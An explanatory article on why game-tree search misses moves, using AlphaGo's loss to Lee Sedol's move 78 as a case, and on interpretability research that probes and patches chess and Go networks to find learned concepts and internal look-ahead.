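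In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied such positions, which they call shallow traps, where a plausible move gives the opponent a short forced win. They found these traps surprisingly often in chess, even in grandmaster games, and argued that such traps are unlikely in Go. UCT failed to identify the traps in chess and spent much of its time exploring far deeper lines than it needed to. A minimax search, which assumes the best reply at every step, identified them.

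UCT had no policy head that could give the winning reply a low prior, and no value head that could detect that the reply wins. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to Leela, whose network may detect a trap without search. But it does show that a search can miss a refutation for reasons other than a low prior, because UCT tries every move at a position before it concentrates on any of them.

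### Lee Sedol's move 78

The best-known case of a neglected reply comes from the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's diary of the match (Hassabis, 2016), reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played move 78, in the centre, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

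Google published a summary after the match that gives move 78 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". The same passage gives AlphaGo's move 37, from the second game, the same chance of being played "by a human". Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, describes the source of such numbers in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. AlphaGo's policy network learned to imitate human experts' choices, and the search used it as a guide. The figure is therefore almost certainly the policy network's estimate, before any search, of how likely a strong human was to play that move in that position. It doesn't measure how good the move was, how likely it was to win, or how much of the search went to it.

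DeepMind's accounts don't show whether AlphaGo's search had visited move 78 before Lee played it. With a prior of 0.01 percent, the search is unlikely to have examined the move thoroughly, but AlphaGo used different settings from Leela's, so the table above isn't conclusive. The search chose move 37 despite the same prior. One likely reason is that move 37 was a candidate for AlphaGo's own next move, at the root, where every simulation starts. Move 78 was an opponent's reply, so it could be tried only in the smaller number of simulations that reached that position.

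The low prior cannot explain the whole defeat either. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo's next search started from a position that contained it, but AlphaGo misjudged the position for eight more moves. Hassabis tweeted that the value network's output was around 70 percent at move 79 and "then dived on move 87", according to us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*. Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that the policy network had also failed to guide the search to the right continuation after move 78.

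David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said after the game that it was hard to predict where a self-taught program's knowledge would have holes, and hard to find them through internal tests alone, beSUCCESS reported. Ordinary test games rarely reach positions that expose these holes, but a strong opponent may look for such positions, as later attacks on Go engines did systematically.

### Remedies and what they cost

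Training can make an omission permanent. A root move with no visits has a share of zero in the training target, so each update pushes its prior lower, and the next search is even less likely to try it. Adding noise to the root priors interrupts this cycle. If noise makes up 25 percent of the priors and there are 30 legal moves, it contributes an average of 0.8 percentage points per move, but it is uneven, so a few moves get far more. A good move that gets a large share can collect visits, and training then raises its prior. The noise also weakens the search during training, since most of the moves it promotes are bad. It does not directly change the priors of replies deeper in the tree, and engines switch it off in matches.

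Leela's guaranteed first visit uses one simulation per legal move, or about 30 out of 861 in a typical position. A single leaf value can be misleading, so KataGo forces further visits. In Wu's paper, a full training search must give every root move it has visited at least √(2 · P · N) visits, where P is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits. For a move with a prior of 1 percent and a total of 600 visits, that comes to three or four. The search could have used these visits on better moves.

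KataGo's developers have also started some of its self-play games from positions where the network had overlooked a strong move. The search can then consider that move at its root, and the resulting visit counts train the policy head. Sandmann and colleagues' results suggest why this could work. Their puzzle positions had most likely never come up in Leela's training, but if they had, the training target would nearly always have favoured the solution. However, someone has to discover a blind spot before the program can train on it, and too many unusual positions could distort the network's play in other positions, as training on puzzles alone did to BT4.

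Training without a search has a similar limit. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 through searchless self-play, they added a penalty for abandoning moves to which the original network had given substantial probability. BT4's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent. In the newly solved puzzles, the solution had been the original network's second or third choice. Training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability of less than about 5 percent.

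Gumbel AlphaZero, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, changes the search itself. They pointed out that AlphaZero's training can fail to improve the policy head if the search doesn't visit every root move. Their program draws a random set of candidate moves, favoring those with higher policy-head probabilities. It gives each candidate the same number of simulations, drops the weaker half, and repeats with the remaining moves. With 16 simulations and four candidates, each candidate gets two visits and the best two get four more each. If the program drew two candidates in the three-move example, C would be one of them about 15 percent of the time, while the ordinary search doesn't try C in its first 36 visits.

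The method works well with small budgets, but it will still usually fail to sample a move with a very low prior. The method also makes the tree harder to read, because the last two candidates finish with equal visit counts. The counts alone therefore no longer show which move the agent chose, and the random numbers that helped to settle the choice have to be saved with the tree.

### Reading a gap in the tree

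If a move has zero visits, the search obtained no evidence about it. Suppose the policy head gave a sacrifice a prior of 0.1 percent and the search ended before trying it. It would be false to say that the engine rejected the sacrifice. The tree records the prior, which caused the omission, but not why the policy head assigned that prior.

A reader can also work out how close the move came to being searched. At 10,000 visits, Leela's c has grown to about 2.64, so a move with a prior of 0.1 percent has a bonus of 0.26 against a gap of 0.35. It would get its first visit at around 14,000, so it is missing partly because of when the search stopped. A move with a prior of 0.01 percent has a bonus of only 0.03 and would still be missing if the search ran ten times as long. Forcing the engine to search either move would show whether it was any good, but would produce a new tree.

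Missing replies are harder to find because nothing at the root shows them. The reader has to open the positions along the main line and look for legal moves with no visits, especially in positions that have few visits and where the value depends on the opponent having no better move.

If the tree contains a forced mate, with an answer to every legal defence, the reader can ignore the attacker's untried moves, because none could produce a better result. But if the search has left any legal defence unvisited, the tree doesn't yet contain a proof of the mate.

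## What researchers can read in the evaluation network

A saved tree may show that the search neglected a sacrifice because its prior was 0.1 percent, or that it preferred one line to another because their leaf values were 0.62 and 0.55. The reasons for those figures lie in the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the network processes a position. Researchers have found many familiar ideas from chess and other games in these activations, so such networks are not entirely opaque.

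### How a concept probe works

A probe tests whether the activations contain usable information about a chosen concept, such as the safety of White's king. Researchers first write a function that computes the concept from the board. They run the network on many thousands of positions, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple model that predicts the concept from them. Then they test the model on new positions. The usual probe is linear:

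estimate = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful model could work out the concept for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed layers with 16,384 activations each and added a penalty that drove most of the weights to zero.

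For a concept with a numerical value, they measured accuracy as

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always guesses the average has an r² of 0. An r² of 0.75 still leaves a typical error half as large as the concept's standard deviation, so if that standard deviation is two pawns, the probe is typically off by about one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the result so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time then scores 0.8.

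A probe's high score means little without a comparison. The number of queens is plain from the network's input, so a probe could find it in any layer, even in an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input to see what the network's processing contributed. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to rule out probes flexible enough to fit anything. A layer can't add information, since every activation is computed from the board, but it can make information easier to extract, much as unscrambling an image's pixels makes the image easier to understand.

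Even a well-controlled probe shows only a correlation. It may have detected something that usually accompanies the concept, or the network may encode the concept without using it. Researchers can test this by changing the concept and seeing whether the output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen is pinned against its own king, for example, moving the queen to safety removes the pin but also puts the king in check. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, though it may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

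### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network for the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins, contested files and many features of pawn structure. They took the positions from 100,000 human games, and most probes used about 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so any human concepts in its network had to come from self-play. They repeated the probes at each of 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps, which showed roughly when and how deep in the network a concept became readable.

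Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, separately compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He saw 100 games from each pairing and wrote his assessments before he saw the other results.

| Training steps | Probes and value head | Kramnik's view of the games |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material starts to affect the value; Stockfish's total score is still hard to read | Crude sense of what pieces are worth |
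| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to affect the value | Sound on material, poor at judging attacks |
| 64,000 | Probes recover Stockfish's total score with r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer on | Better at king safety |
| 128,000 | Accuracy for Stockfish's score levels off | Much better at judging which attacks succeed |

The two accounts agree well, and a second training run produced a very similar pattern in the probes. Both results make it less likely that the probes found patterns unrelated to how AlphaZero plays.

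Probes detected with high accuracy whether the opponent could capture a queen or was threatening mate, which hints at some look-ahead inside the network. They were less accurate on the general threats term in Stockfish's score, perhaps because the network evaluates threats differently than Stockfish does, or because it spreads the information over more activations than the probe could use.

In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats and for the difference in material peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information in further calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Concepts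 such as control of the centre and knight outposts were readable with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. This makes a leaf value harder to explain, because the value head reads the last layer of the shared body, where some human concepts are hardest to find.

The concepts that were hard to read at every layer were disproportionately about pawns. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The probe may be the cause, since there are many pawns and a probe limited to a few activations may not be able to cover them all.

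The probe's largest errors partly reflect a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest from the real one. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search plays exchanges out before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for such captures. AlphaZero has no such rule, so its network has to account for them.

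### Rebuilding the score from named concepts

A probe predicts a concept from the network. McGrath and colleagues also did the reverse and predicted the value head's output from concepts, using a weighted sum squeezed into the range from −1 to +1:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

The list c contains the concepts' values in a position, and the weights show how much each concept contributes to the prediction. When c held only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. When c held six of Stockfish's broader terms instead, material gained weight first, and king safety, threats and mobility gained weight later in training. Space had little weight, and imbalance, which scores particular combinations of pieces, had almost none.

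These weights describe the value head's average behaviour over about 100,000 positions. Researchers can use them to infer that an extra rook probably raises a leaf's value, and by roughly how much, but not to establish how the network computed the value of any particular leaf.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, applied the same approach to Stockfish, which at the time could evaluate positions with either a neural network or its old hand-written function. The old function adds up 13 terms, so they could fit a similar sum to the network's scores and compare the importance of each term in the two evaluations. They measured importance with Shapley values, which average a term's contribution over all possible combinations of the other terms. They found, for example, that the network, unlike the old function, can detect certain threats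 without search.

The sum explains the network only as well as it matches the network's scores. It probably leaves something out, because Stockfish gained 80 Elo as soon as it adopted the network. Better weights on the old terms might account for some of that gain, but programmers had tuned those terms for years, so much of it probably comes from patterns the terms don't capture. Stockfish's network is shallow and has no policy head, so it is only a rough guide to the networks in Leela and AlphaZero.

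Some of a network's move priors may have no explanation in chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting parameters and compared the priors for Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening.

| Black's move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

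Opening theory regards the two moves as about equally good. One training run gave the knight move a prior of 5.5 percent, and another run of the same training gave it 92.8 percent. The random start, and the games that followed from it, explain the low prior better than any concept the network might have learned, such as a flaw in the move.

### Finding a concept and using it

Probes don't show whether an agent can act on a concept. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared probes with tests of play, using the strongest of the Hex agents that Jones had trained for the scaling study. They examined nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

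For each pattern, the researchers made 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserved the information but made the patterns meaningless in Hex. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the rearranged boards from its accuracy on the real ones, a difference known as selectivity. If a probe scored 95 percent on real boards and 70 percent on rearranged ones, the selectivity would be 25 points, and only those points would count as evidence that the network had learned the pattern.

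To test play, the researchers built 100 boards for each pattern. On most of these boards, the opponent attacks the pattern, and the agent wins if it completes the connection and loses otherwise. When the test involves cells that no longer affect the result, the agent passes the test by leaving them empty.

The probes found immediately winning patterns mainly in the network's last layers, and patterns that would matter only later in the game in the middle layers. By the end of training, the agent could also use all the connecting patterns to win. But Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the agent and the probe made mistakes on the same boards, so they can't say that the encoded pattern caused the winning move. They also concede that an agent could pass every connection test with one general skill, interrupting an opponent who is about to win.

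Their most useful finding for reading search trees is that the agent with search passed the tests earlier in training than the policy head alone. Early in training, the tree therefore shows the connecting move being chosen despite a low prior because the lines below it scored better. Later, the move starts with a high prior, and much of the reason for playing it is in the network.

### Using the tree to read the network

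Researchers can only probe for concepts that someone has already defined, so probes can't discover ideas that are new to people. Schut and colleagues (2023, journal version 2025) avoided this limit by using AlphaZero's search trees to supply the examples. They collected positions in which a later version of AlphaZero chose a different move from an earlier one, reasoning that the stronger version's choice might depend on an advanced idea.

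The researchers took two lines of play from each search tree, the one AlphaZero preferred and one it had rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which positions in the preferred line scored higher than those in the rejected one. A direction is a list of weights, like a probe's, and they favoured directions with few non-zero weights. Both lines start from the same position and share most of its features, so the direction should mainly reflect the differences between them. For concepts that already had names, they instead compared positions that had the concept with positions that didn't.

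This procedure produces many directions, most of little interest. To find the ones an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from, Schut and colleagues trained that version on positions that scored highly on each direction, where it usually chose different moves from the final version. They discarded most directions, keeping one only if this training made the earlier version agree more often with the final one on new positions of the same kind, and if training on random positions didn't help as much.

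Researchers tested whether a candidate direction in AlphaZero's activations was new by running the network on its own games and on those of strong human players. For each set of games, they found the main patterns of variation in the activations and tried to rebuild the direction from them. They counted the direction as new if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the human games. This is a reasonable filter, but because it compares activations rather than human knowledge, it may count an idea as new when grandmasters understand it but seldom get the chance to play it.

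The puzzles for the four grandmasters came from the surviving directions. Their improvement suggests that the puzzles for a direction share something a strong player can learn, but it doesn't show that anyone had decoded the direction itself. The grandmasters saw positions and lines of play, and had to put the idea into words themselves.

Schut and colleagues used the tree's preferred and rejected lines to explain the network, whereas someone reading a tree usually hopes the network will explain a leaf value. A saved tree is therefore useful as data even where it doesn't explain a decision. But mistakes in the tree carry over into the directions the method finds. If the search rejected a good line because of one bad leaf value, the method treats that line as an example in which the concept is absent.

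### Features that nobody named in advance

Researchers can build a feature dictionary without labels or a search tree. Monroe and colleagues built one for Maia-3, a chess transformer, by training a transcoder. This auxiliary network learns to reproduce part of Maia-3's computation using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team then looked at the positions that activated each feature most strongly and tried to work out what those positions had in common.

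The researchers' dictionary has 8,192 features. They annotated the first 20 from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. They report that many of these features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. Maia-3 processes each square separately, so they could also see which squares activated a feature. This helped them interpret some features that had made no sense from whole positions.

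Maia-3, however, was trained to predict the moves of human players on Lichess, and its largest version predicts 57.1 percent of them correctly. A network trained to imitate people should contain many human concepts. AlphaZero was not trained that way, so the older and simpler probes of AlphaZero are better evidence about self-play networks. Monroe and colleagues also call their interpretability findings preliminary.

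Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3's attention heads, which carry information between squares. The network takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can change the level of play it imitates without changing its parameters. At each rating from 700 to 2500, in steps of 100, Litman removed each of the network's 128 heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average layer of the heads, weighted by the size of these changes, gives the typical depth of the computation behind the move.

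For knight moves that attack the king and queen together, that depth increased by 0.88 layers from the lowest to the highest ratings. Litman then edited the boards so that the same knight move attacked only the king or only the queen. In these tests, the full fork moved 0.86 layers deeper, the check alone 0.40 and the attack on the queen alone 0.34. The fork's shift is larger than the other two combined, which is consistent with the network treating a fork as more than two separate attacks. Quiet moves and blunders also moved deeper, so part of the effect is unrelated to tactics.

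Removing a head and measuring the change gives causal evidence, which probes don't provide. The result also suggests that a computation found in one layer under one setting may depend on other layers under another, so a map of a network made under one setting may not hold in others. But Litman measured move scores, which correspond to priors, and did not test what determines the value head's output.

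### Why one leaf scored 0.62 and another 0.55

None of these studies explains the difference in value between two leaves of a search tree. A reader could run probes on both positions and learn, for example, that material is equal and that the king is safer in the one worth 0.62. King safety would then be a sensible hypothesis for the gap of 0.07. To confirm it, the reader would have to show that changing the encoded king safety changes the value by about that amount, and that no other difference between the positions matters as much.

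Named concepts would have to predict the value head extremely well to explain a gap this small. Suppose leaf values have a standard deviation of 0.5 across positions, and the prediction errors for the two leaves are independent:

| r² of the prediction | Typical error for one leaf | Typical error for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

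Even at 0.99, the typical error is as large as the gap. Two leaves from the same tree are often alike, so some of the error would cancel and the requirement may be less strict. Still, a set of concepts could account for nearly all the variation in the value head's output yet fail to explain the comparison that decided a move. Large differences are much easier to explain. If one leaf is worth +0.80 and the other −0.30 because a queen has been lost, the piece weights that McGrath and colleagues recovered already account for most of the difference.

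The main reason for optimism is that researchers can intervene on the network. Schut and colleagues altered activations and showed that at least some readable directions affect the policy head. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the value head, removing one feature at a time at both leaves and recording how much of the 0.07 gap disappears. The features may interact, so their separate effects may not add up to the full gap, but researchers would at least learn how much remained unexplained.

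A move's average value may also be easier to explain than the value of a single leaf, because averaging cancels most independent errors. If all the errors were independent, even the prediction with an r² of 0.75 would give the average over 1,000 leaves to within about 0.01. But the positions below a move share most of their pawns and often the same exposed king. If the list of concepts omits something that matters in those positions, the prediction will be wrong in the same direction at nearly every leaf, and averaging will not remove the error.

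## Look-ahead that happens inside the network

The network may itself work out future moves while it computes a prior or a leaf value. The saved tree would then hold only part of the agent's look-ahead, because it records only the moves that the search explored. It would contain every future move that influenced the decision only if the network evaluated each position without looking ahead.

BT4's results without search give some reason to suspect that the network looks ahead internally. It solves 99.6 percent of mates in one, 97.0 percent of mates in two and 70.7 percent of mates in five, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. A mate in five is nine plies long. The network may calculate part of the line, or it may recognise the kind of position in which such a mate exists. Solve rates can't distinguish the two, so researchers have examined the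 network's computation.

### Patching, ablation and the logit lens

Activation patching tests whether the activations at one place in a network affect its output. Researchers alter a position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the best move changes. They run the network on both versions, then rerun it on the original with the activations at one place, such as one square at one layer, replaced by those from the altered version. If the probability of the original's best move falls sharply, that place held information the network needed.

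Attention ablation blocks information from passing between chosen squares. Each attention head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, that sets how much information passes between them. Researchers set one or more of these weights to zero and measure how much the output changes.

The logit lens shows which move the network would choose if it stopped early. Researchers pass the activations from a middle layer directly to the policy head, skipping the remaining layers. The name comes from logits, the raw scores that the policy head turns into probabilities.

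The logit lens only reads the activations, as a probe does, whereas patching and ablation change them. It decodes the activations with the network's own policy head instead of a newly trained model.

### A rook that hasn't moved yet

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used patching and ablation to study how a 15-layer Leela transformer, older than BT4, computes its move probabilities. They needed positions where look-ahead would help, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three plies. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because a simple rule of thumb might be enough for those, and the puzzles that the main network failed. About 22,500 remained.

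In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count both players' moves, so the rook move is the third. The activations on h4 strongly affect the network's choice of the knight move, even though the rook is still on d4 at that point.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. Patching the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a move with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so a drop of 1.88 would take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the first move's target or the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50 percent to 37 percent.

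The important square changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the square that differs between the two versions of the position, in the middle layers it is the third move's target square, and in the late layers it is the first move's target square. An attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), appears to carry information from the third move's target to the first move's. Setting the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the network must have other routes for this information.

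Some of the network's other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 heads. They suspected that these heads help to work out what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached. To test this, they used puzzles that continued beyond the third move and whose third move was by a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked the heads for that type of piece from carrying information away from the third move's target square. This lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for a different type of piece made little difference.

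A probe trained on the network's activations also predicted the third move's target square when given the first move's target. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, against 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The test puzzles are favourable cases, because the dataset contains only puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line.

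The evidence that the network represents the opponent's reply is much weaker. Patching the second move's target square had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply in most of these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. But a tree search can reach the rook's mate only through the pawn's capture, so without this effect, the evidence that the network calculates one move after another is incomplete. Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't describe the network's algorithm, that they followed only one line per puzzle, and that their puzzles are unusually complex.

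### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a network with random parameters, which suggests that seven plies is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

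The effect of patching the fifth move's square depended heavily on where the preceding moves landed. It was strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the player moved to the square the opponent had just entered. Cruz found signs of the same ordering at the first three moves and later in the line, and L12H12 seemed to respond to it at each stage.

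A procedure for stepping forward through a game would work like this, because it could apply the same operation at each step. But a detector for the sequence of sacrifice, capture and follow-up would also work like this if it could recognize the sequence anywhere in a line. Cruz describes the mechanism as a general form of pattern matching.

Cruz also tested whether the network takes account of more than one line, which Jenner and colleagues had left open. He used 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability about evenly between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the follow-up square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single line, but they suggest that both follow-ups influence the choice at the same time.

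*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines rival moves in BT4 with a different method. The researchers trained transcoders, like those used on Maia-3, to reproduce the network's feed-forward parts, which process each square separately. They trained similar sparse replacements for the attention parts. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square. The researchers then removed features one at a time, recorded how much the probability of a chosen move changed, and linked the most influential features into a "reasoning pathway" for that move.

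Researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two leading moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7.05 percent of the distinct features across both sets. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the sets shared only about three features, or 1.63 percent.

BT4's policy head scores each move from the activations on its starting and ending squares. That would encourage separate computations for rival moves whether or not they contained any look-ahead. This is a simpler explanation for the separation than look-ahead, although the computations do look a little like branches of a tree. The overlap was larger, at 13.7 percent, when both moves started from the same square.

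Each replacement also accounts for more than 60 percent of the variance in the output of the part it replaces, but the worst leave nearly 40 percent unexplained, so a pathway may omit something important.

One of the paper's case studies shows how a single reply can affect a prior. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture on g7. One feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied this feature's activation to h7, as if the rook could recapture there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3 percent. The prior therefore depends partly on whether Black can capture the queen.

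The researchers also found that removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no obvious part in the mate, raised the mate's probability to 91.7 percent. They attribute this to features that give too much weight to defence. A search would visit the queen capture early because of its high prior and score the resulting position as a win under the rules of chess. The tree would record the checkmate, but not the g2 pawn's effect on the prior.

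### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 14. They first checked that the middle layers' choices were meaningful by having the network play games with its later layers switched off.

| Last layer in use | None | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
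|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength barely changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The rise begins at the layer that contains L12H12, as one would expect if look-ahead started to influence the choice there. Other computations in the same layers could also explain it.

The last layers make the network much stronger overall, but they also discard some correct answers. In each of the 8,648 puzzles whose search results appeared above, at least one earlier layer ranks the solution first, but the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". About 87 percent of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of the puzzles the network's final choice is a quiet move.

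Some of these early successes could be due to chance, because there are so many layers to choose from. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments, this time using the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Setting the same weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this reduced the solution's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in puzzles the network solved.

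The look-ahead therefore appears to work in these puzzles, even though the network chooses another move. In 63.4 percent of them, the solution still ranks first after the last attention step, so the network switches moves in the feed-forward step that follows.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe moves. They measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change several terms in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

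To test whether this preference causes the network to drop the solutions, the researchers steered the network by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They calculated the directions from ordinary positions, then used 10,000 general puzzles to find the best layer and strength. The best setting, which reduced the emphasis on countering the opponent's threats at layer 13, raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. It also recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting.

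The 71.7 percent is probably an overestimate of how often a preference for safety suppresses a move the network had already calculated. The same setting solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the gain may not come from restoring a solution the network had found. Because most forgotten puzzles call for a sacrifice or a check, a more aggressive network would solve more of them even if its look-ahead had contributed nothing. Random directions had much less effect, which supports the idea that a preference for safety matters.

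Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several networks but ran the causal tests on only one. Stockfish's terms also may not match the concepts the network uses.

Even with these limits, the results suggest that a low prior doesn't necessarily mean the network missed a move's follow-up. The network may give a sacrifice a low prior even though its middle layers represent the follow-up and rank the sacrifice first. The search usually corrects the final choice, as the earlier tests showed, but the tree records only the low prior and not the middle layers' ranking.

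### Calculation or recognition

Traces of future moves could also come from pattern recognition. Jenner and colleagues' network learned from searches that an earlier Leela network had run. From enough of them, it could learn to associate an arrangement of knight, pawn, rook and king with a sacrifice on g6 and a mate on h4. The activations on h4 would then affect the network's output, and a probe could find the third move, even if the network computed nothing about the position after the pawn captures on g6. Cruz says his experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

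Ladders in Go show how a network can predict the result of a long sequence of moves without playing through it. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it. The attacker captures the group if the chase reaches the edge, but a defending stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, usually lets the group escape. Human players check a ladder by following the diagonal or imagining the moves.

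Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, typically gives the move that continues a ladder a probability of about 40 percent when the board has no ladder breaker and about 3 percent when it has one. Most of this drop depends on one of the network's 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. Replacing that channel's activations in the first five layers with those from a board that has a breaker produces about 80 percent of the drop.

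The channel's activations are nearly the same when a small change to the board removes the ladder, so the channel is not tracking the chase. It also responds to the breaker almost as soon as information can travel across the board to the ladder, which leaves little computation for simulating the chase move by move. The network is also less accurate on ladders that start out unusually short or long. These results suggest that the network detects a stone in the right place and has learned what that stone usually implies for the ladder.

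Evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, points towards planning. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies that found planning inside neural networks: *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026). In both, the planning mechanism affected the network's output. The first study is especially relevant because model-free agents learn by trial and error, so their plans can't have been copied from the results of a search. But Taufeeque and colleagues' network is recurrent, so it can run the same layers many times, whereas Leela's network passes each position through its 15 layers once. The Sokoban results therefore show that training can produce planning, but they don't establish that this happened in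 Leela.

Unfamiliar positions can help distinguish calculation from pattern recognition. Suppose a researcher changes the puzzle with the knight sacrifice so that Black has a different best reply and the rook should mate on another square. A network that calculates should represent the new third move, even if the new arrangement is rare in its training data, whereas one that recognises a pattern may still represent h4. Cruz proposes testing the network on positions absent from its training data and on chess with slightly different rules.

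Another test would change the network's representation of the second move and check whether the third changes, as it should if the network calculates the third from the second. Cruz's probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching showed no direct role for those moves, which favours recognition. The experiment with the piece heads favours calculation, because it suggests that the network uses the moves a rook could make from a square it hasn't reached.

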